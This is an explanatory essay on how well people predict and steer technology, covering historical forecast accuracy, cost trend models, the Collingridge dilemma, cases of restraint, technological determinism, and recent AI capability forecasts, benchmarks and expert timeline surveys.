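Scenarios can reveal overlooked possibilities. Before *Gradual Disempowerment*, most discussions of losing control to AI involved deliberate misuse or a sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues described a way of losing control that requires neither, and a government that protects itself only against rogue machines would not notice it. One coherent scenario of this kind is enough to refute the belief that people would automatically stay in control if AI systems were obedient.

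It takes much more to show that an outcome is likely. If a story needs five steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of about 33%. Adding detail makes a story easier to imagine but cannot raise its probability. But several different stories may end the same way, so doubts about one do not make the ending unlikely.

Scenarios also tend to describe machines more carefully than institutions. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain that people with sweeping visions treat general AI as a kind of alchemy that dissolves human institutions. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a forecast of the next five years that fits this complaint. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions eerily accurate, but its predictions about society were mostly wrong in direction, as Kokotajlo acknowledged.

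This record is a reason to doubt detailed stories about how governments and voters will react to fast AI, whether they end well or badly. It is a weaker reason to doubt simple mechanisms such as the race, which requires only two rivals and a large enough prize.

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045 because they think the future depends too much on political choices. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would be much like 2025. For the longer term, they point to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

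## The historical record of predicting and steering technology

General AI can weaken people's ability to predict and steer technology only if they have that ability now. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the Industrial Revolution suggests that nobody can foresee particular inventions a century ahead. The evidence is better for shorter periods, because researchers have checked how accurate old forecasts were.

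### How old forecasts turned out

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, compared forecasts that gave a date with what later happened. They counted a forecast as a success if its date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 would succeed if the event happened between 2007 and 2013.

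In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) review this work and report that about 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with only 14% of those for 11 or more years ahead. The long-range forecasters did worse even though the scoring rule gave them a wider margin. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters expected events too late as often as too early, so adding a few years to every date would not have fixed the problem.

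Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, reported much better results for military technology. They took 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 to 1 for how far it had come true, and the average score was 0.76. A forecast counted as entirely true if anyone in the world had built and tested the system, put it on sale or used it, even experimentally.

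The gap between 14% and 0.76 is partly due to different scoring methods. Fye and colleagues tested whether forecasters got the date right, while Kott and Perconti tested whether a technology existed by a deadline. Under the second method, a prediction of a laser-guided tank shell for 2020 would count as fully correct even if an army had one in 2001. Armies also pay for much of the research that makes such predictions come true, so a good score may reflect their steering of technology as well as the forecasters' foresight.

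Kott and Perconti acknowledge the more serious limitation that they did not count technologies the forecasters failed to mention. A forecaster who names ten weapons, eight of which appear, scores 80% even if the list omits the period's decisive weapon. Von Neumann feared that kind of surprise, and these scores don't measure how often it happens.

Forecasters have done best with information technology. In the military study, forecasts about sensors, communications and computing scored 0.87 on average, and those about weapons, vehicles and armour scored 0.65. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, found a similar gap among 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967 as very likely by the year 2000. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communications.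 Albright attributed this to computing power already getting steadily cheaper in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend.

Some long-range forecasting studies are too small to show much. Kott and Perconti cite a 1981 study with 18 yes-or-no predictions about mental health care 30 years ahead, 13 of which were right. Coin tosses would get at least 13 right about one time in 20.

### Why costs are easier to predict than inventions

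If steady trends explain the success with computers, forecasters should be able to predict other technologies that have such trends. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested this on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and milk. The researchers picked a past year and used only the data available then to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. Repeating this for every possible starting year gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

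Their model is a *random walk with drift*:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and n(t) is a random shock. Shocks have lasting effects, so if a silicon shortage makes solar panels 10% more expensive this year, next year's cost starts from that higher level.

A forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and assumes that it will continue. The forecast can then go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, and the estimate of μ is itself slightly wrong, which matters more with every year that the forecaster extends it. If τ is the number of years ahead, the average squared error is proportional to

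τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from the shocks and the second from the error in the trend. With m = 5, as in most of the tests, the sum is 1.2 for one year ahead, 30 for ten and 100 for twenty. The typical error is the square root of this sum, so it is 5 times as large at ten years as at one, and about 9 times as large at twenty. Even if a forecaster knew the trend exactly, the shocks would make the typical error about 4.5 times as large at twenty years as at one.

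The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula implies, because a shock in one year tends to be followed by another in the same direction. After Farmer and Lafond adjusted the model for this, it matched the errors well at nearly all horizons up to 20 years. This let them estimate how uncertain a forecast was, which experts rarely manage. Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and continuing the trend gives about $0.15 in 2030. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%.

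Engineers often use a different rule, *Wright's law*, which relates cost to the total number of units that manufacturers have produced so far. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two rules and finds that their forecasts usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. The choice of rule matters more for steering, because if producing more panels makes them cheaper, a government can speed up the fall in cost by subsidising sales.

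Faster-improving technologies have been harder to forecast. On the line that Farmer and Lafond fitted to their data, a technology whose log cost falls by 0.05 a year has typical yearly shocks of about 0.06, while one whose log cost falls by 0.5 a year has shocks of about 0.4. Technology that improved ten times faster would have forecast errors about seven times as large at the same horizon. Farmer and Lafond knew of no prior reason to expect this pattern. It comes from comparing different technologies, so it may not hold for a single technology that speeds up. If it did hold, a speed-up from general AI would make even cost forecasts much less reliable.

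Low costs do not guarantee rapid adoption. Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated the growth of solar power, without giving error margins, and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They warned that production was more likely than cost to stray from an exponential trend. In 2024, solar panels produced about 7% of the world's electricity and a smaller share of its energy.

A cost series also begins only after someone has invented the product. It averages over thousands of small improvements by many firms, so one failed project hardly changes it. A new invention, however, may depend on a single idea, and Popper's argument rules out predicting that idea in full. Someone plotting transistor prices in the 1970s could have predicted from the graph that computing would become very cheap, but not that people would invent social media.

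### The Collingridge dilemma

People who want to steer a technology need to know its effects as well as its price. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, habits and jobs depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

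Companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923 because lead made engines run more smoothly. Some doctors warned of poisoning straight away, but researchers needed decades to establish that small doses harm children. By then carmakers had designed their engines around the fuel and refineries had invested in making it. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended keeping alternatives available and choosing technologies that people can easily correct if they turn out badly. This approach, like the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for AI, works only if people can correct a technology before it becomes entrenched.

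### Three attempts at restraint

The dilemma describes a tendency, and people have sometimes escaped it. The table compares three technologies that governments tried to restrain.

| | Nuclear weapons | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Human germline editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What people restrained** | Spread to more countries | Production and use | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo |
| **How long** | Since 1970, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1989, under the Montreal Protocol | Since the technique became practical in the 2010s |
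| **Why it mostly held** | Scarce materials, inspections, protection by allies | Few producers, affordable substitutes, trade limits | Wide disapproval, small benefits, safer alternatives |
| **Where it failed** | Nine countries have the weapons | Factories in China secretly made a banned chemical in the 2010s | A Chinese scientist produced three edited children |

Nobody restrained the invention of nuclear weapons. The United States built them because it feared that Germany would do so first, although the German programme was far from succeeding. Efforts to limit the spread of these weapons have been more successful. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas reported in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that countries started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes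 and abandoned most of them.

Governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because they shared Kennedy's fear that nuclear weapons would spread. Scored as a forecast, his warning would still count as a failure. Successful steering can make a good forecast look bad, which makes it harder to measure prediction separately from steering.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer, were common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had measured serious damage. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which was far worse than the models had predicted.

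Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. At first it required them only to halve CFC production, but they had agreed to review the limits as evidence came in. By 1992, rich countries had promised to stop production by 1996. The forecast was good enough to get governments to act, and they later corrected for its errors. A few large companies made most of the chemicals and were developing substitutes, so the ban cost them less than a ban on refrigeration would have. Monitoring also worked. In 2018, scientists found from air samples that someone was making CFCs again, traced much of the pollution to eastern China, and saw emissions fall soon afterwards.

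Germline editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit. Many countries ban starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though some allow laboratory research. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins, and a third child followed. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and no clinic openly offers the procedure. However, a small team had been able to violate the restrictions, and in 2025 a few American start-ups announced that they would work towards edited babies.

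None of these cases resembles the race between two rivals described earlier, in which each side gains by ignoring the danger whatever the other does. Couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually screen their embryos instead of editing them, and a country that keeps using CFCs gains little military power. Nuclear weapons come closest, but restraint depended on materials that inspectors could track and on powerful countries that wanted to stop others from getting the weapons.

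### Weapons nobody built

Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint succeeds because they forget the dangerous weapons that governments declined to build. For example, the United States never built a nuclear bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed, which would have had about 670,000 times the power of the one dropped on Hiroshima. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, and treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War. Many other abandoned projects may have left no public record.

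Some of the examples in Verfassungsblog do not show anyone deliberately steering technology. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in America to drivers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but poor batteries would also explain it. Such cases suggest that technology could have developed differently, but not that anyone could have chosen how it developed.

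Other projects may have ended because they were useless or too expensive. Giving up a nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, took little restraint, because it was heavy, costly and dangerous to its own crew. Maas accepts that the motives are often difficult to separate, and finds genuine concern about risks, treaties or public opinion in only a few cases. Historians also can't calculate a success rate, because nobody has a list of the tempting and dangerous technologies that governments considered.

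The historical record shows that governments do not always build technologies that would give them an advantage. Maas was cautious about applying this finding to AI. He thought restraint had been easier when a technology needed many years of investment before it earned any money, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 he judged these conditions weak or absent for AI.

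### Does technology steer itself?

*Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than people shape it. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner examined why people feel that technology is out of control. He described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their aims to suit the means they have. People still make every decision in such cases, but no one chooses the overall direction. For instance, a city that builds motorways to help residents get to work may end up moving homes and shops to suit the motorways.

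The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, make a much stronger version of the argument. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that people will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever they choose. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it from reaching the valley floor.

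Their main evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to produce aluminium. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Spanish and the Aztecs both had irrigation, money, cities on a grid and professional armies, though their ancestors had been separated for more than 10,000 years.

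Simultaneous invention shows that a technology rarely depends on one person. Without Alexander Graham Bell, Americans would still have had telephones, because Elisha Gray was developing one at the same time. But both men worked in the same country, with the same telegraph industry and patent law. A government that changed those conditions might have influenced both of them, so their simultaneous invention is weak evidence about whether governments can steer technology.

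Comparing separate civilisations is a better test, and the results are mixed. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Drago points out that the peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but did not use wheels for transport. A common explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods on the llamas' backs.

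A determinist might reply that premodern societies don't count, because societies that make such choices now fall behind their competitors much faster. In *No True Scotland*, Maas responds that historians disagree about whether cheap coal, printing or a culture of improvement caused the Industrial Revolution. Each explanation makes different earlier technologies essential, so nobody can yet say which differences between premodern societies were irrelevant. He concludes that historians should consider all these societies and weigh each case separately. That is reasonable, but an example from a kingdom without industrial rivals is still weak evidence about companies that compete today.

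Barnett and colleagues rely on failed bans for their modern evidence. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American attempts to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. They say that nuclear power was easy to restrict because other fuels could replace it, whereas nuclear weapons spread because they had no substitute. They accept that the world has refrained from cloning people, but note that cloning would take decades to give a country any advantage. The same could be said of germline editing.

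Drago objects that this makes the theory impossible to refute. If people forgo a technology, the theory's defenders can say that the advantage was too small or that not enough time has passed. To test the theory fairly, they would have to say in advance which technologies are decisive and how long a ban must last to count. His counterexample is renewable energy. Governments subsidised it for decades while coal was cheaper, until it could compete. This changed the order in which technologies became useful by making a safer one arrive earlier.

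The political scientist Allan Dafoe offered a way to reconcile the two sides in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He argued that military and economic competition limits which technologies societies can refuse, because those that fall behind lose wealth, power or independence. This pressure is most visible over long periods and across many countries, while historians who study a single country over a decade find plenty of choice. If he is right, societies could regain control through agreements that stop rivals from gaining an advantage when one of them holds back.

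Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology or regulate its use, which concedes more than their title suggests. Delay is a form of steering, because ten more years to test safeguards could determine how much harm a dangerous technology does, even if every country has it a century later.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier defends human agency partly on political grounds. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), he denied that technology creates itself and argued that a society which treats it as autonomous ends up denying people influence and dignity. This is a reason to want determinism to be false, but it doesn't show that determinism is false. *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that belief in determinism can have effects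 of its own. The Mechanize essay, for example, ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, and an engineer who thinks that full automation is inevitable has less reason to refuse to work on it.

If determinism is right and the path of technology is fixed, people have never had much control over it, so general AI can't take that control away. Prediction should be easier, though, because a forecaster would need to understand only physics and incentives and could ignore elections, treaties and protests. If choices matter, people have more control to lose, and a forecaster also has to predict those choices, which Kennedy failed to do.

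### Human inventors at human speed

In every case so far, people made the inventions and worked at roughly the same speed as the officials who regulated them. This may explain some of the successes. Kott and Perconti note that a major weapons programme takes about two decades from concept to first use, and the underlying science often takes another ten years. Many of the weapons of 2020 were therefore already in laboratories when forecasters wrote about them in the 1990s. If AI cut the whole process to three years, someone forecasting two decades ahead would have far fewer early signs to work from.

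Cost forecasts have a similar weakness. Farmer and Lafond's method worked even though their data include some sudden changes of trend, but none of those changes came from replacing human researchers with machines. After a change of that kind, a forecaster would have to estimate the new trend from scratch. Monthly data might make this faster, if the new trend lasted long enough to measure.

The ozone treaty came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's calculation, and rich countries took another nine to end CFC production. The chemicals changed little during those 22 years. If inventors had worked ten times faster, chemists would have found substitutes sooner, but new hazards would also have arrived before negotiators had dealt with the old ones, as in the example of viruses and vaccines.

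General AI would also change who could break a restraint. He Jiankui needed colleagues with rare skills, any of whom could have refused or reported him. An AI system that supplied those skills would remove this check. Even with excellent technical advice, a group that wanted a nuclear bomb would still need enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are large and hard to hide. Restraints that depend on scarce materials are therefore more likely to survive general AI than those that depend on scarce expertise.

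## Forecasts of AI progress and surveys of experts

Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster were harder to forecast. AI has improved very quickly, and since 2022 forecasters have made enough predictions with specific dates that others can check their accuracy.

### Trends that held

Developers can predict well how much error a language model will make when it guesses the next word of a text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that this error falls along a smooth curve as developers use larger models, more text and more computing power. Developers can use these *scaling laws* to estimate a large model's error from much smaller models. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had predicted GPT-4's error from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

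Knowing that a model will have a lower error isn't enough to predict which tasks it will be able to do. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a more direct measure of what models can do, because it combines results on many tests. According to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At that rate, the best model of September 2026 should have scored about 166, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167. Epoch AI estimated the rate from data up to December 2025, so only the nine months after that test it.

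Before April 2024, the index rose about half as fast. A forecast that extended the slower rate from that month would have been about 17 points too low by September 2026, which is the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, partly made this mistake. He explains in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the two trends.

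### The dispute over emergent abilities

Even when an overall score rises smoothly, particular abilities can seem to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One example was adding three-digit numbers. Wei, Tay and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

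Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a correct answer has L symbols and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is

p^L

If a model has probability p of getting each symbol right independently, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts its chance of getting a ten-symbol answer entirely right from 0.1% to about 3%, which looks like no progress. Raising p from 0.7 to 0.9 lifts that chance to 35%. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for a near miss.

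Later work supported a position between the two. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that, even under smoother scoring, models did no better than guessing on some tasks until their next-word error fell below a certain level. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would manage it without such training. In the best cases, this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

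Developers can therefore foresee some jumps, but not far ahead. Smoother scoring doesn't make the jumps unimportant. A program with one wrong line may not run at all, so people who want working programs care about the all-or-nothing score.

### Forecasts that missed

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry staff, policy researchers and economists. The panel also includes members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records at predicting political events. In late 2025 the institute asked the panel to predict the best score any AI system would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2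 had reached 33% by the time the institute published the results.

Luck may explain part of this miss, because the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a model that solves 20% of such problems on average would get at least five right about one time in six. But Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, which would be eight problems. A model that averages 20% would solve at least eight less than 1% of the time.

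The table compares this forecast with others. The second row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and the rest from Todd. The time horizon in that row is the length of software task that an AI system completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Annualised* revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

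| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Panel experts, late 2025: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% within weeks |
| Longest 80% time horizon | Panel experts, spring 2026: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd, 2025: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
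| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*, April 2025: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| First AI solution of a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI claimed one in September 2026 |

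The last row is provisional. OpenAI says its model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000, but mathematicians may need years to validate the proof. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had been less sceptical than the researchers in the table. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems by 2040.

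Forecasters made similar mistakes in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that AI systems did better than forecasters expected on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than specialists did, so their skill at predicting elections and wars evidently did not carry over to AI.

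Some groups did better. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, collected volunteers' forecasts for 2025 and took the median on each question. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that these medians were about right for test scores, too low for revenue and too high for how much the public would care about AI. The volunteers mostly expected human-level AI soon, with a median date of 2030. Progress has been slower overall than *AI 2027* predicted, at 70–90% of the scenario's pace according to Todd, although its revenue forecast was too low.

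Todd concludes that almost everyone expected AI progress to be slower than it was, except the heads of AI companies, who expected it to be slightly faster. He writes that he would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months. The misses provide less evidence than their number suggests, because one cause can produce many of them. For example, if a new training method makes all models better at reasoning, forecasts about programming, mathematics and revenue will all be too low.

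Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Earlier experts overestimated the pace of progress. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

### From almost nothing to almost everything

Results on the ARC-AGI-3 test show that a low score can give little warning of rapid improvement. The ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal themselves. People can solve all of the games. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put the best AI score at 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

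The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also gives a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it remembers. The foundation got 62.7% with the same kind of harness it used for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that had memory features designed by OpenAI. A forecaster who predicted the model's abilities perfectly could still have been wrong about its score by 37 points if they had assumed the other harness.

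In hindsight, the three comparable scores lie close to a steady trend. The odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) roughly tripled each month from March to July, and grew at nearly the same rate from July to September. But in March forecasters had only one score, so they had no trend to extrapolate. Three scores from different models are also weak evidence for a trend.

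Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score at launch was about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch AI published corrections after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In September GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems in a corrected version of Tier 4, and then the last one. The scores are not strictly comparable because of the corrections, but the corrections can't explain most of such a large rise.

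A test that every leading model passes no longer helps predict what the next model will do. A passing score also doesn't show how capable a model is outside the test. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, said it was not claiming that GPT-6 Astra was general AI.

### A ruler that was too short

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, designed a measure that should not run out at 100%. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to an AI system. It fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

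chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b describes how quickly the system's success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the system's *50% time horizon*.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. The next leading model METR tested, Claude Mythos Preview, was too capable for METR to measure its horizon precisely with the same tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put it at 16 hours or more and warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable.

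To find h, METR needs tasks that the system fails about half the time, and it had too few that were long enough. New ones are slow to make, because someone has to devise a task that takes an expert a week or more, and METR then has to pay experts to do it. If the horizon doubles every four months, tasks eight times as long would let METR keep measuring for only another year.

METR could still measure the 80% horizon because it depends on shorter tasks, and put it at 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. But the 50% measure failed in the same months that AI companies reported AI was taking over more of their research. If this was speeding up progress, the horizon should have started doubling faster, but METR could no longer tell whether it had.

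Estimates of the doubling time already differed widely. METR estimated about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and 89 days since 2024, while several later estimates were about four months. Starting from 16 hours, a year of doubling every seven months gives about 52 hours, a little over a working week. Doubling every four months gives 128 hours, and doubling every 89 days gives about 275, or nearly seven working weeks.

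Even an exact measurement of the time horizon would not have shown when general AI would arrive. The AI Futures Project used METR's measure to predict when a company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% horizon that AI would need to reach this point from three years to one year, because a new model had impressed him. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted that any finite horizon would correspond to AI this capable. They preferred instead to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

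### What researchers expect

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first results, from 352 respondents. Some of them judged one version of an argument about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do nearly all research and development and the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

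The researchers estimated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct". Of those who answered, 12% chose "quite likely", 17% "likely" and 21% "about even". The other half doubted the argument, with 24% choosing "unlikely" and 26% choosing "quite unlikely", which meant less than roughly a one-in-five chance. They were judging the speed of progress, not whether people could control it.

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. About 10% of those invited replied. The survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to compile its invitation list.

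Respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date by which they thought this had a 50% chance of happening has moved earlier with every round of the survey.

| Year of survey | 50% date for every task |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

If forecasters have already taken everything they know into account, new evidence should move their dates later about as often as earlier. Three moves in the same direction could be chance, but the 12-year fall between the 2022 and 2023 surveys suggests that many researchers had not expected that year's developments, which included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

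The wording of the question matters even more than the year. AI Impacts asked other respondents when machines could fully automate every occupation, and they gave a 50% chance of this by 2098, 56 years later than the equivalent date for every task. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the two dates ought to be close. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions may explain part of it. The gap was 69 years in the 2023 survey, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). A government would plan for dates decades apart depending on which answer it used.

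Respondents estimated the chance that future AI progress would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the average was about 18%. The question combines two very different outcomes, and nobody can check the estimates against past cases. The answers show that many researchers take a permanent loss of control seriously, but not how likely it is.

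The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026, using a demanding definition of general AI. The system would have to be on the market, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters' median was 2047.

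News reports often leave out the condition. Multiplying the experts' two median answers gives a chance of only about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and about 20% by 2039. This calculation is rough because the median respondent on one question may not be the median respondent on the other.

Most of these dates are far later than the ones company leaders give. The same panel underestimated progress on programming tests, which is a good reason to move its dates earlier. But those errors don't show how much earlier, because general AI also requires reliability and the ability to learn on the job.

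### Dates that moved in both directions

Even forecasters who study AI full time have changed their dates considerably. *AI 2027* described AI taking over programming and becoming superintelligent in 2027, though its authors' own median dates were somewhat later. At the end of 2025 they pushed their forecasts further into the future. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that progress was slower than in the scenario and that his prediction was now "around 2030". The group's new model put superintelligence in 2034.

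Kokotajlo and colleagues report that by April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. The team revised its forecasts again in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that an AI system able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development.

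They calculated that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. However, METR's estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the total speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, which would be much less surprising.

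The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi, 2026), put the chance of a system of this kind arriving in 2027 at somewhat less than even. He worried that some people were overreacting to the same evidence, and argued that they should have made much of the revision to their views months earlier.

Dates on Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make forecasts, have also moved both earlier and later. In 2020, its users expected general AI in about 50 years, according to Todd's *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025). By December 2024, their median date was 2031. In July 2026 it was October 2032, more than a year later, even though AI had improved rapidly in between. To count as general AI in this forecast, a system must also be able to assemble a complicated model car, so slow progress in robotics could delay the date even if AI advances quickly at intellectual work.

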